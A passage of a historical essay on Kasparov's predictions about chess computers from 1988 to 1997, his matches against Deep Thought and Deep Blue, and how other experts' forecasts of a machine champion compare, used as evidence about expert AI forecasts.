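# Kasparov's predictions about chess computers, 1988–1997, and their use as evidence about expert forecasts of AI

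## The games: Kasparov against Deep Thought and Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, world chess champion from 1985, played three matches between 1989 and 1997 against a line of machines that began as a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University and was later developed at IBM. He beat Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989 and its successor, Deep Blue, 4–2 in February 1996, then lost to an improved Deep Blue 3½–2½ in May 1997. In the late 1980s he had said that no machine would ever beat him, and people debating AI forecasts now cite the case as evidence that experts underestimate machines in their own field. How well it supports that claim depends partly on how the games went and how strong the 1997 machine was.

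Kasparov came from Baku, then in the Soviet Union, and became a grandmaster in 1979. (Grandmaster is the highest title in chess; a few hundred players held it in the late 1980s.) At 22 he became the youngest world champion up to that time, and he stayed at the top for twenty years, according to the journalist Sean O'Neill. Graduate students built Deep Thought with no official sponsor and roughly $5,000 of seed money, according to its builders' paper, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). In November 1988, it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play when it defeated Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in Long Beach, California.

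### How a chess machine searches

Deep Thought and Deep Blue both combined a search, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores a position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to the earliest days of computer chess.

Starting from the current position, the program lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. These lines form a tree, in which each level is one ply, or one move by one side. No computer can follow the tree to the end, because chess allows roughly 10^120 different games, so the search stops at some depth and the evaluation function scores the positions reached. The score starts from a count of pieces and pawns, then is adjusted for factors such as where the pieces stand, how the pawns support one another and who controls the centre. Deep Thought's function had about 120 adjustable parameters, which its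 builders set automatically by fitting them to the moves in 900 master games.

The program then works backwards. Suppose high numbers favour White. Where it is White's turn, the program takes the highest value among the positions one ply further on, and where it is Black's turn, it takes the lowest. Once the values reach the current position, the program plays the move with the best value. This is the minimax procedure, which amounts to assuming that the opponent will always find the best reply.

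The program can skip much of the tree. Suppose White's first candidate move leads to a value of 10, and the program finds that Black's first reply to the second candidate brings the value down to 0. Black can do at least that well, so the second candidate is worse than the first, and the program doesn't need to check Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) found that it cut the count from 46,828 positions to 9,050 in a small test position searched to three plies.

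Pruning saves more as the search gets deeper. According to Hsu and colleagues, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and by about six with it. An eight-ply search with pruning therefore covers 1.7 million positions instead of some four trillion. At Deep Thought's speed of 750,000 positions a second, that would take a little over two seconds instead of 67 days.

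Stopping a search at a fixed depth can make the program misjudge a position. If the last ply is a queen taking a knight defended by a pawn, the piece count shows a knight won, even though the pawn can take the queen on the next move. Programs therefore keep searching through the captures until the position is quiet. Deep Thought's designers also made it search deeper along lines where one side had only one good reply.

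Programmers in the 1970s noticed that a program's playing-strength rating rose by about 200 points for each additional ply (one move by one side) it searched. Each extra ply takes six times as much computation, so a machine a thousand times faster can search nearly four plies deeper and gain close to 800 points. Based on this rule, the designers planned a thousandfold speed-up and hoped to beat the champion as early as 1992. But the rule came from observing much weaker programs and was not certain to hold at the champion's level.

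### October 1989

Kasparov met Deep Thought on 22 October 1989 at an art school in New York. The computer stayed in Pittsburgh and sent its moves by telephone. Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* reported that Kasparov had prepared by studying 50 of its games. He played Black in the first game and won slowly, by positional pressure, in 52 moves. He played White in the second, captured the machine's queen on move 18 and won when its operators resigned after move 37.

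Published figures for the machine's speed that day differ. Sports Illustrated gave 720,000 moves a second, and The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ `Mates Computer* gave more than 700,000. The designers wrote a year later that Kasparov had faced an experimental version with six processors, capable of more than two million positions a second. The two lower figures look like those of the standard two-processor machine, so the designers' figure is probably right. The faster version also ran experimental software that was later found to have defects. The designers called its play in the match "rather disappointing", though the result did not surprise them.

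It should not have surprised anyone who looked at the ratings. Chess uses the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Sports Illustrated listed Kasparov's rating as 2,795 and Deep Thought's as 2,551. That 244-point difference gave Kasparov an expected score of about 0.80 per game, or 1.6 points over two games, and he scored 2.

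The two ratings may not be on the same scale, however. Deep Thought's rating came from the US Chess Federation, while Kasparov's appears to be an international one, and American ratings of that period ran about 100 points higher than international ratings for the same strength. Subtracting 100 points from Deep Thought's rating raises Kasparov's expected score to 0.88 a game. But Deep Thought had performed above 2,600 since August 1988, and using that figure without the correction lowers his expected score to about 0.75. The 2–0 result is consistent with all of these estimates, and two games are too few to show which is most accurate.

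### The fast games of 1994 and the match of 1996

In 1994 Chess Genius became the first program to beat Kasparov in an official game, knocking him out of a rapid tournament before losing to Viswanathan Anand in the next round. Short games favour machines. By the arithmetic above, cutting the thinking time from three minutes a move to thirty seconds reduces a program's search depth by only about one ply, whereas a human in a hurry starts to overlook things. The serious test remained play at tournament time controls, such as 40 moves in two hours.

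Kasparov played a six-game match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia from 10 to 17 February 1996. Deep Blue's team had by then worked at IBM for about six years, and the machine searched roughly 100 million positions a second.

Deep Blue won the first game in 37 moves. No computer had previously beaten a reigning world champion under tournament time controls. Kasparov levelled the score by winning the second game in 73 moves, which the machine played without its library of prepared openings because of a configuration error. The third and fourth games were drawn after 39 and 50 moves. In the fifth, the IBM team declined Kasparov's offer of a draw at move 23 and lost. Kasparov won the sixth in 43 moves after shutting the machine's pieces into a corner, where they could do almost nothing.

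Kasparov won the match 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that he called his loss in the first game a wake-up call. He used the remaining games to find the machine's weaknesses, and most observers thought afterwards that he had been getting stronger as the match went on.

### The rematch of May 1997

IBM came back with new chips and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, who had worked full-time on the program's chess knowledge since August 1996. The company gave the speed as about 200 million positions a second, twice that of the year before. A technical description of the system in the *Computer Chess Club Archives* gives a lower average for actual play, 126 million a second in searches longer than a minute. The match ran from 3 to 11 May in New York, again over six games at tournament time controls.

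Kasparov won the first game in 45 moves, after giving up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn to reach the kind of position that computers handled badly. Deep Blue won the second, also in 45 moves, with what Schaeffer and Plaat called outstanding positional chess. Kasparov resigned that game in a position that analysts on the internet soon found to be a draw. In the third he played an eccentric first move to take the machine out of its prepared openings, and drew. He had winning chances in the fourth but ran short of time and drew again. He also drew the fifth after having the better position, and later analysis found that he could have won from move 44. He lost the sixth in 19 moves and less than an hour, after allowing a well-known knight sacrifice in the opening.

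Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov made that last blunder by playing two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had chosen the dubious line on purpose, because he thought a computer would not give up a knight without a concrete gain in view.

The Elo formula can also convert a match score into an estimate of how much stronger the machine was than Kasparov. If s is a player's share of the points, the implied rating difference is 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)). Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, a share of 0.583, which implies an edge of only about 58 points. With only six games, this estimate is very imprecise. The spread of the results gives a standard error of about 0.15 on the share, so a conventional 95 per cent range runs from a machine roughly 160 points weaker than Kasparov to one 350 points stronger. If Kasparov had played on in the second game and drawn it, with the other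 results unchanged, the match would have finished 3–3.

Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who worked on game-playing programs, declined to conclude that the machine was the better player. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, whereas a human challenger would have had to qualify, so Deep Blue had not shown how it would fare against other leading grandmasters, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

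The result also fits poorly with the old rule about speed. Under that rule, going from 750,000 positions a second to 200 million should add just over three plies, or about 600 points. Adding that to Deep Thought's rating and subtracting 100 points for the American scale gives about 3,100. Kasparov was rated 2,820 at the time, so the match score puts Deep Blue nearer 2,880. Each extra ply seems to have been worth less at this level than in the 1970s, though the range above is too wide to be sure.

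### The dispute, and Kasparov's retraction

Kasparov complained about the conditions during the match and at greater length afterwards. IBM was his opponent, the sponsor and the organiser. It would not give him printouts of the machine's calculations during the match, though it later put the logs on the internet. He had seen none of the new machine's games, while its team could study hundreds of his. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the complaint about the games may have had some justification, since the team had prepared most heavily for the openings it expected from him. None of that preparation came up in the match. The rules also let the programmers alter the machine between games, as a team member confirmed in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*.

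Schaeffer and Plaat agreed with Kasparov about IBM's double role but noted that it had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions."

Kasparov also made a more serious charge, suggesting that a human player had intervened in the second game. On move 37, Deep Blue could have gone after pawns with its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move that left him without counterplay. Kasparov was convinced that computers always took the material. He was even more puzzled that the same machine had then missed the draw at the end of the game.

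Chess programmers found the move easy to explain. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on it, instead of the usual three, because the value of the queen move fell as the search went deeper, while the bishop move kept the gains without the drawbacks. The drawing line at the end of the game was a few plies too deep for it to find. Klein later tested the position on a modern computer with Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996, which first preferred the queen move and switched to the bishop move after a few hours. The test does not show that an ordinary machine of 1997 would have found the move in time for a game, but it does show that a program of that generation could find it without human help, given enough computing power, which Deep Blue had.

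Kasparov seems to have misjudged what kind of opponent he faced. He had used the commercial program Fritz to judge how computers play, and Fritz was known at the time for snatching pawns. Schaeffer and Plaat also partly attribute his defeat to his refusal to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. But his team also overestimated the machine. When Deep Blue made a strange rook move at the end of the first game, they concluded that it must have seen a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, later said that the move was a bug.

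He withdrew the accusation twenty years later, in his book *Deep Thinking*. For years, when asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, he had said "I don't know." *Kasparov thinks deeply about his battle with a machine* (2017), a review of the book, quotes him as saying that his answer "is now 'no.'" According to Klein, he also admitted in the book that he had been wrong and owed the team an apology. By then he also thought less of the chess that he and the machine had played.

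### The matches of 2002 to 2006

IBM refused another match, so the best players could only be tested against other programs. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain. Kramnik had much of what Kasparov had asked for: a copy of the program to practise against for several months, and a guarantee that its code would not change during that time. In January 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior, which searched three million positions a second, and that November he drew 2–2 with another version of Fritz. The two best players in the world therefore drew all three matches, even with fairer conditions and against much slower hardware than Deep Blue's.

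That balance lasted about two years. In 2005 a purpose-built machine named Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, 5½–½. That November, three former champions lost 8–4 to a team of three programs in Bilbao. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz there, on 21 November, is the last known human victory over a leading program under normal tournament conditions. In late 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, still the world champion, 4–2 without losing a game, although Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

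Deep Fritz ran on ordinary processors and examined about eight million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. Plaat notes that better software nevertheless let it search to an average depth of 17 or 18 moves in the middlegame. By 2009 a mobile phone program that searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second was playing at grandmaster level, and it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* now rates the best programs at about 3,600, nearly 800 points above Kasparov's rating in 1997. No world champion has played a major match against a computer since Kramnik's defeat.

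## What Kasparov said, and his reasons

People who cite Kasparov as an expert who got it wrong are usually thinking of his prediction "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He made at least five others about chess computers between January 1988 and October 1990, and some were much better.

### The predictions of 1988 to 1990

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether any computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Hsu and colleagues opened their 1990 article with this exchange. Ten months after the press conference, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, then ranked 96th in the world. It also won five other games in that tournament and tied for first place, so the win over Larsen was not a fluke. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 per cent in ten tournament games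 against grandmasters.

Kasparov had some evidence for his answer. In Hamburg in 1985 he had played 32 chess computers at once, including the best models from the four leading manufacturers, and won every game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that the score did not surprise people much at the time. But those were commercial machines, and research machines were improving faster. In 1987 ChipTest, the predecessor of Deep Thought, won the North American computer championship without losing a game, searching more than 400,000 positions a second.

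The "never" sentence comes from an interview in issue 55 of the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*. The chess historian Edward Winter translated the interview into English in *Chess and Computers*. The interviewer pointed out that two top grandmasters, Larsen and Lajos Portisch, had lost to computers, and asked whether a computer would one day be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination.

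Kasparov probably said this before he beat Deep Thought in October 1989, although people often retell it as a boast made just after that match. Winter gives the year as 1989 but no month. The interviewer brought up Larsen's defeat of November 1988 but not Kasparov's own match, which would be an odd omission if he had already played it. The numbering of Winter's notes also suggests an earlier date. The interview is item 1802, which falls between item 1784, where the July–September 1988 issue of a computer-chess journal is described as just out, and item 1862, where readers' replies to Kasparov appear, still in 1989. Early 1989 is therefore the most likely date. If so, Kasparov had just seen his Paris forecast fail and responded with a stronger one.

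A second famous remark, that a machine able to beat the champion could also write the best plays, is less well sourced. Kasparov supposedly made it after the October match, but it does not appear in the match reports in Sports Illustrated and The Harvard Crimson, or in *Deep end*, the grandmaster Raymond Keene's Spectator column that month. The closest wording is in the French interview, where Kasparov asked whether the interviewer could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview itself. Both remarks rest on much the same idea, that chess at the top draws on the whole of human intelligence, so a machine that mastered it could do everything else too. Deep Blue beat him but could not write a sentence, and machines that could write poems and conduct interviews came about a quarter of a century later, from a different line of research.

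Kasparov became more specific after he played Deep Thought. The Harvard Crimson reported his prediction that machines would be able to beat strong grandmasters in two or three years. Keene reported a weaker prediction, that Deep Thought would approach grandmaster level in that time, and thought even this was optimistic. Keene's version was too cautious when Kasparov said it, because Deep Thought had already beaten Larsen and, a few weeks before the match, the American grandmaster Robert Byrne. The Crimson's version was roughly right, though it is hard to grade exactly because "strong" has no fixed meaning. In August 1993 an IBM machine won an informal match against Judit Polgár, the top-ranked woman in the world, according to the newsgroup posts collected in Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015).

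The weekend after the match, Kasparov visited Harvard, where he beat seven masters and a commercial chess program simultaneously. Dattner (1989) reported in *Chess Champion Kasparov Crushes Harvard, 8-0* that Kasparov expected to outwit computers "for at least another 10 years". He reasoned that people had to program computers, whereas he could "create something new".

This forecast had a deadline, so its error can be measured. He needed to stay ahead until late October 1999, but he lost the rematch in May 1997, about two and a half years too soon. If the test is one game at tournament time controls, the forecast failed in February 1996, after six years and three months. By either test it was much more accurate than his Paris forecast, which failed ten months into a period of twelve years. The error in the "never" prediction can't be measured this way, because the prediction had no deadline.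 No event could have confirmed it, and it would have been equally wrong whether he lost in 1990 or in 2040.

At Harvard he also heard that some of Deep Thought's designers were joining IBM to build a machine that would search a billion positions a second. According to a newsgroup post of 1 November 1989, he answered that he would find a way to deal with computers once they were strong enough to worry about.

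In a private message to the designers, which Hsu and colleagues quoted in October 1990, Kasparov conceded that a machine of that speed might defeat ordinary grandmasters, and added, "But not Karpov and me!" Deep Blue beat him at about a fifth of that speed. Anatoly Karpov never played Deep Blue, but he had played Deep Thought in February 1990, in a game with one hour for each side. The machine stayed level for 50 moves, then blundered in a clearly drawn position and lost. The close game suggested that the gap between the machine and the best players was smaller than Kasparov's 2–0 win had made it look.

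In less than three years, Kasparov went from saying that no grandmaster would lose to a computer in the twentieth century to saying this only of himself and Karpov.

### What he said in 1996 and 1997

Kasparov was more guarded by the time he played Deep Blue in Philadelphia. According to Maclean's *Chess Master Beats Computer* (1996), he told reporters he was "a cautious optimist in the progress of the human brain" and still believed "there are some horizons it will be very difficult for a computer to cross." He no longer said "never", but he gave no date, so these remarks can't be scored for accuracy.

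The match had shaken Kasparov. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who helped organise it, said that losing the first game was "quite a shock to his whole physiology". After drawing the fourth, Kasparov told reporters, "I'm exhausted - I'm dead."

Even so, he seems to have gone into the rematch expecting to win. Twenty years later, in a Talks at Google conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, he called his preparation for 1997 "quite lousy" and said he had realised only a week before the match how difficult it could be. When he resigned the last game, he attributed the defeat to his state of mind, saying "I lost my fighting spirit" (Weber 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*).

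### Why he expected to keep winning

Kasparov had an argument for exempting himself. Put together from his message to the designers and his remarks in 1989, it runs as follows:

1. Chess machines have characteristic weaknesses.
2. The very best players can study a machine and prepare to exploit those weaknesses.
3. However fast the machine becomes, it will keep weaknesses large enough for such a player to win.

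His belief in human creativity supported the last of these claims. If a machine can only follow its program, a player who keeps inventing new problems should always find one that the programmers did not foresee.

The match of October 1989 went almost exactly as this argument predicts. Keene wrote that Kasparov had learned from Deep Thought's earlier games that it gave way under slow strategic pressure and played badly in openings outside its usual repertoire. Kasparov used both findings. In the first game, the machine rated its position as favourable after 18 moves. Nine moves later it still rated the game as level, though Keene judged its position strategically lost. It then moved its king back and forth because it could find nothing useful to do. In the second game, Kasparov set out to create a new opening that the computer could not break down, and he soon won its queen.

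In 1996 Kasparov had no such games to study. The few that Deep Blue had played against other computers came from a different version of the machine, and he told Hassabis that the one in Philadelphia was "a black box". He had to find its weaknesses while playing it. He lost the first game, then won three of the next five and drew the other two. So a top player could still find and exploit a machine's weaknesses, but only after seeing it play.

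He did not get the games before the rematch either, because the contract entitled him only to those from official tournaments, and Deep Blue had played none outside the laboratory. He later said he should have read the fine print. The lessons of Philadelphia would not have been a safe guide either, because the IBM team spent the fifteen months between the matches repairing the faults he had found. They had told Scientific American after the first match that they could have turned it around by patching "some potholes". Kasparov had himself described the contest in 1989 as a grandmaster against a "machine coached by humans", and if the coaches could learn from each defeat, his finding a weakness also helped them to remove it.

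The 1997 rematch disproved the claim that computers' weaknesses would always be large enough to decide a match. Deep Blue still had weaknesses, and Kasparov exploited them to win the first game, but they no longer decided the match. In 1989, Winter had described two possibilities: programmers might teach machines to judge long-term plans, or machines might become so good at calculating variations that their inability to plan would hardly matter. Both approaches contributed to Deep Blue, since a grandmaster had worked on its chess knowledge, but the quiet bishop move that so disturbed Kasparov in the second game came from searching deeper.

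Kasparov's one-point loss to Deep Blue in 1997, without having seen its games, is weak evidence against the claim by itself. The later matches are better evidence. In 2002 Kramnik only drew, even though he had a copy of his opponent's program to practice against, which Kasparov had not had.

Kasparov also left out the weaknesses of the human player. In 1989 he complained to Sports Illustrated that computers had no energy or fear and fought "until the very end and sometimes beyond". He treated this as a defect then, but later saw it as their main advantage. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, that machines have a "steady hand" and that people cannot stay vigilant enough even if they understand chess just as well. His own play in 1997 fits that explanation, since he missed a win in the fifth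 game and collapsed in the opening of the sixth.

### Forecasts or bravado

A champion about to play a machine in public has reasons to sound confident whatever he believes. The money was a modest one in 1989, when Kasparov received a fee of $10,000. It was larger in 1996: the winner took $400,000 and the loser $100,000, according to *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, an account of the match. (Maclean's gave his prize as $550,000. Maclean's is a Canadian magazine, and this is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars.)

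He also had a business interest in chess computers, though it did not obviously push him towards dismissing them. Eight of the 32 machines he played in Hamburg were "Kasparov" models from the electronics firm Saitek. He got into trouble against one of them and worried that, if he failed to win, people would say he had thrown the game for publicity.

His stake in human chess probably mattered more. He told Sports Illustrated that he could not imagine living with the knowledge that a computer was stronger than the human mind, and that he had challenged Deep Thought "to protect the human race". If he lost, he said, human chess would become "second class" and nobody would care about it. These are reasons to want the machine to lose, but they don't support a prediction that it would.

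Still, there is good evidence that he believed most of what he said. He made the claim about Karpov and himself privately, to the people building the machine, who were especially unlikely to believe a bluff. He also made modest forecasts. Dattner reported that Kasparov, at Harvard, gave himself only "about five or six years" more as world champion, so he expected to lose his title to a person well before he lost to a computer. He kept the title until 2000.

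Kasparov's conduct before the rematch is the strongest evidence that his confidence was sincere. If he had privately feared Deep Blue, he would have insisted on seeing its games and would have prepared hard. Instead he signed a contract that denied him the games and, by his own account, prepared badly. His "never" of early 1989 may well have been bravado, since he talked about machines wanting to be champion much as he might have talked about an impertinent challenger. The ten-year forecast and the message to the designers look sincere, so they are the better test of his judgement.

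### How he later explained it

By 2010 Kasparov was writing that computer superiority in chess "had always been just a matter of time". He told Hassabis that the real turning point was the first game of the 1996 match, because a machine that can beat the champion once will eventually beat him in a match. In MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When* (2022), he called that game "the writing on the wall". He also said there that chess had turned out to be another closed system that greater computing power was bound to crack, and that people often miss the early signs that machines are about to take over.

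This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but he did not hold it at the time. If he had read the first game that way in 1996, he would hardly have waited until a week before the rematch to take the danger seriously. He probably missed the warning because he won the match. The 4–2 score showed that he was still the better player, but only the first game helped predict what would happen next, because it showed how far the machines had come since 1989.

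Hassabis asked him how long he could have held out at his best. "Maybe two, three years," Kasparov said, and Hassabis agreed. That would have taken him to 1999 or 2000, almost exactly the date he had forecast at Harvard. The estimate is flattering, but his two drawn matches against strong programs in 2003 make it believable.

In 2026 Kasparov returned to the subject in a Washington Post interview with the journalist Damir Marusic, published in Greek as Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026). Marusic asked whether recent advances had changed his view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. Kasparov said the past six months had increasingly confirmed that view. He regards AI as an excellent tool and does not expect a superintelligence that replaces people. He argued that progress has come mainly from computing power,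 which is not enough. He admitted that he had no final answer to what intelligence is, but said that those who predict superintelligence don't have one either.

He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that calculation and chess are fairly easy for machines but things a toddler does without effort are hard. His examples were walking, recognising a face and picking up an object. The face recognition example is out of date, since phones have recognised their owners' faces for years.

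That September, in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) called for an optimistic public case for AI, like the one American leaders made for going to the moon. He accepted that the risks were real but thought predictions of the end of the world were "light on specifics". He argued that an AI cannot by itself manufacture the equipment for biological weapons, and that the authorities can watch for suspicious purchases. He expected AI-assisted medicine to lead "almost certainly" to cures. He gave no dates, so these claims will be harder to check than what he said at Harvard.

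Kasparov's central claim has hardly changed since the French interview, when he said, "A machine will always remain a machine, that is to say a tool". In 1989 he gave this as his reason for thinking that no computer would become world champion. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and he still calls them tools. Even if he is right, this belief did not help him predict what they would be able to do.

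## What other forecasters said about the same event

At the World Computer Chess Championship, which opened in Edmonton, Canada, in late May 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players were asked in what year a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Nearly five months after the championship opened, Kasparov told people at Harvard that he would outwit computers for at least another ten years. The survey answers are the best check on whether his view was unusual.

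David Levy and Monty Newborn printed the results in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. A reader named Jay Whitley summarised them in the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). The mean of the answers that named a year was 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. The typical forecast was therefore about three years too late. Kasparov's ten years ran to October 1999, so his was slightly closer.

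The mean leaves out everyone who answered "never", so it understates how sceptical the group was. It is later than the median because some of the dated answers lay far in the future. Whitley listed five of the answers:

- Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Thought's chief designer, said 1994.
- Larry Kaufman, a strong player who also worked on chess programs, said 1995.
- Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, said 2000.
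- Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), said 2014.
- David Cahlander said never.

At a 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Programmers argued about it again at a workshop in late 1988, and Marsland's *Workshop report on "New Technologies for Chess"* records no consensus but "a sense of inevitability". If Whitley's median is right, about half the people in Edmonton expected the champion to lose by 2000. Kasparov's "never" of early 1989 conflicted with that expectation, but his ten-year forecast was consistent with it.

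### Forecasts that came too early

Some predictions were wrong by decades. Winter reprints a January 1952 item from the British Chess Magazine, which reported a designer's claim that his 500-pound computer could play unbeatable chess. A sceptic offered to bet $1,000 on a 20-game match against it, and the computer's side declined. According to Hsu and colleagues, no program could follow all the rules of chess until 1958.

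In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. It took 39 years, as Sullivan (1997) noted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. Simon later said he was off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

The optimists of 1989 and 1990 missed by fewer years, partly because they made their forecasts much closer to the event. Hans Berliner, who led the team behind the chess machine Hitech at Carnegie Mellon, said in January 1989 that his team would have a machine stronger than Kasparov in about three years. Lawson (1989), in *The Pentagon Plays Chess*, described Berliner as the head of the Deep Thought project, but the students who built Deep Thought wrote that they had no connection with the university's chess faculty.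 Levy told Lawson he would happily bet £100,000 against Berliner's forecast, a bet he would have won.

Leinecker's *Deep Thought* (February 1990) reported that Jim Adams of the ACM had predicted a computer would be world champion within four years. That October, Deep Thought's designers wrote that their next machine might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992".

Berliner allowed three years for the event, but it took more than eight. The designers allowed a little over two, counting to the end of 1992, and it took more than six and a half. Both underestimated the time needed by a factor of nearly three, which is not much better than Simon and Newell did.

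John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, made a much more accurate forecast. In June 1989 he wrote in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) that it was plausible a program could defeat the champion under normal match conditions "within the next ten years". Kasparov named almost the same date but expected the defeat to come after it. McCarthy expected the program to use known techniques, faster hardware and probably special chess chips. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, closely matched that description.

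### Two forecasters who became more sceptical

Levy's record is the oddest because he changed his mind so often. In about 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book", and doubted that a program would become an International Master before the turn of the century. By 1979, after some hard games against computers, he told Omni magazine he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would one day be a terrifyingly good champion (the interview is excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be ...*). By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 86 per cent in 14 games against International Masters.

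*When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986) extended the trend in computer programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985, which reached world champion level in 1994. Three years after the article, in Edmonton, Levy gave his own forecast as 2014. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, three years later than the trend implied and 17 years earlier than Levy forecast.

David Levy had reasons to distrust the trend in computer chess. In 1978 he had won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him, and computer scientists had been losing money to him since they first bet against him. After being right for twenty years, he could easily have stayed sceptical for too long.

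In March 1993, four years before the match, Hyatt also moved his estimate later, from 2000 to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years on one problem, the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way but no friendly pawns to defend it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search deeply enough to work it out. He also described a program that kept a rook on the seventh rank, normally a good place for it, when there was nothing there to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere. He thought general rules of this kind would be enough for a machine to beat masters, but not Kasparov or Karpov if they survived the tactics.

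Hyatt's argument is close to Kasparov's, that machines had weaknesses the very best players could exploit. Hyatt knew as much about chess programs as almost anyone, and his examples were real, but he wrongly assumed that these weaknesses had to be fixed before a machine could win a match.

The table gives each forecast's error against May 1997, in calendar years. A minus sign means that the forecaster expected the defeat too early.

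| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | by 1968 | −29 |
| Levy, trend line | 1986 | 1994 | −3 |
| Berliner | January 1989 | about 1992 | −5 |
| Hsu | mid-1989 | 1994 | −3 |
| Kaufman | mid-1989 | 1995 | −2 |
| Hyatt | mid-1989 | 2000 | +3 |
| Levy, own opinion | mid-1989 | 2014 | +17 |
| Cahlander | mid-1989 | never | not measurable |
| Edmonton median | mid-1989 | about 2000 | +3 |
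| Edmonton mean | mid-1989 | 2005 | +8 |
| McCarthy | June 1989 | by 1999 | +2 |
| Kasparov | October 1989 | not before late 1999 | +2 |
| Adams | February 1990 | by 1994 | −3 |
| Hsu and colleagues | October 1990 | perhaps 1992 | −5 |
| Hyatt, revised | March 1993 | 2010–2020 | +13 to +23 |

### Programmers and chess players

The Independent's 1994 column *Chess* said that programmers had once predicted a computer would beat the champion within ten years, that grandmasters had said no computer would ever play at their level, and that "Both were wrong." The claim about programmers fits the table fairly well. The people building the fastest machines all predicted too early a date. Among the other computer scientists, McCarthy was about right, while Hyatt's predictions were at first too late and then far too late.

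The second half is harder to check, because chess players seldom gave dates. Winter collected several of their opinions. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Vasily Smyslov, a former champion, compared chess to music and said a machine could not play it better than a man. David Bronstein expected separate championships for people and machines by 2000, which is what happened. Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years a machine would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters.

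Averbakh's forecast implies that computers would begin competing with grandmasters in 1998. Deep Thought was doing so by 1988, so his date was about ten years too late. The date is close to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, but Averbakh was describing a weaker machine.

Also in 1963, the American writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg expected people to keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain", which later happened. In 1968 Bobby Fischer, the future world champion, thought a computer could eventually become champion, since it couldn't be as hard as getting a man on the moon, but he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. He died in 2008, eleven years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Smyslov later changed his mind. In 2004, after a computer had found mistake after mistake in one of his favourite games, he said it "can outdo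 anyone now".

So not all grandmasters said "never", even in the 1960s. It also isn't always possible to separate players from programmers. Levy was a strong player who wrote about programs, Kaufman was both a player and a programmer, and Berliner was a programmer who had been world correspondence chess champion. The Edmonton survey included both groups, and Whitley's summary doesn't list their answers separately.

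The table is too small and uneven to measure a difference between the professions. It has about a dozen dated forecasts, several from the same people, and Hsu appears both on his own and with his team. Some of the others probably survive because they were bold enough for someone to print them. The Edmonton median is better evidence than any single row because 43 people answered the same question at the same time.

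### Forecasting from speed

The designers' 1992 forecast relied on the old rule that each extra ply added 200 rating points. If the rule held, their planned machine would be rated 3,400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record.

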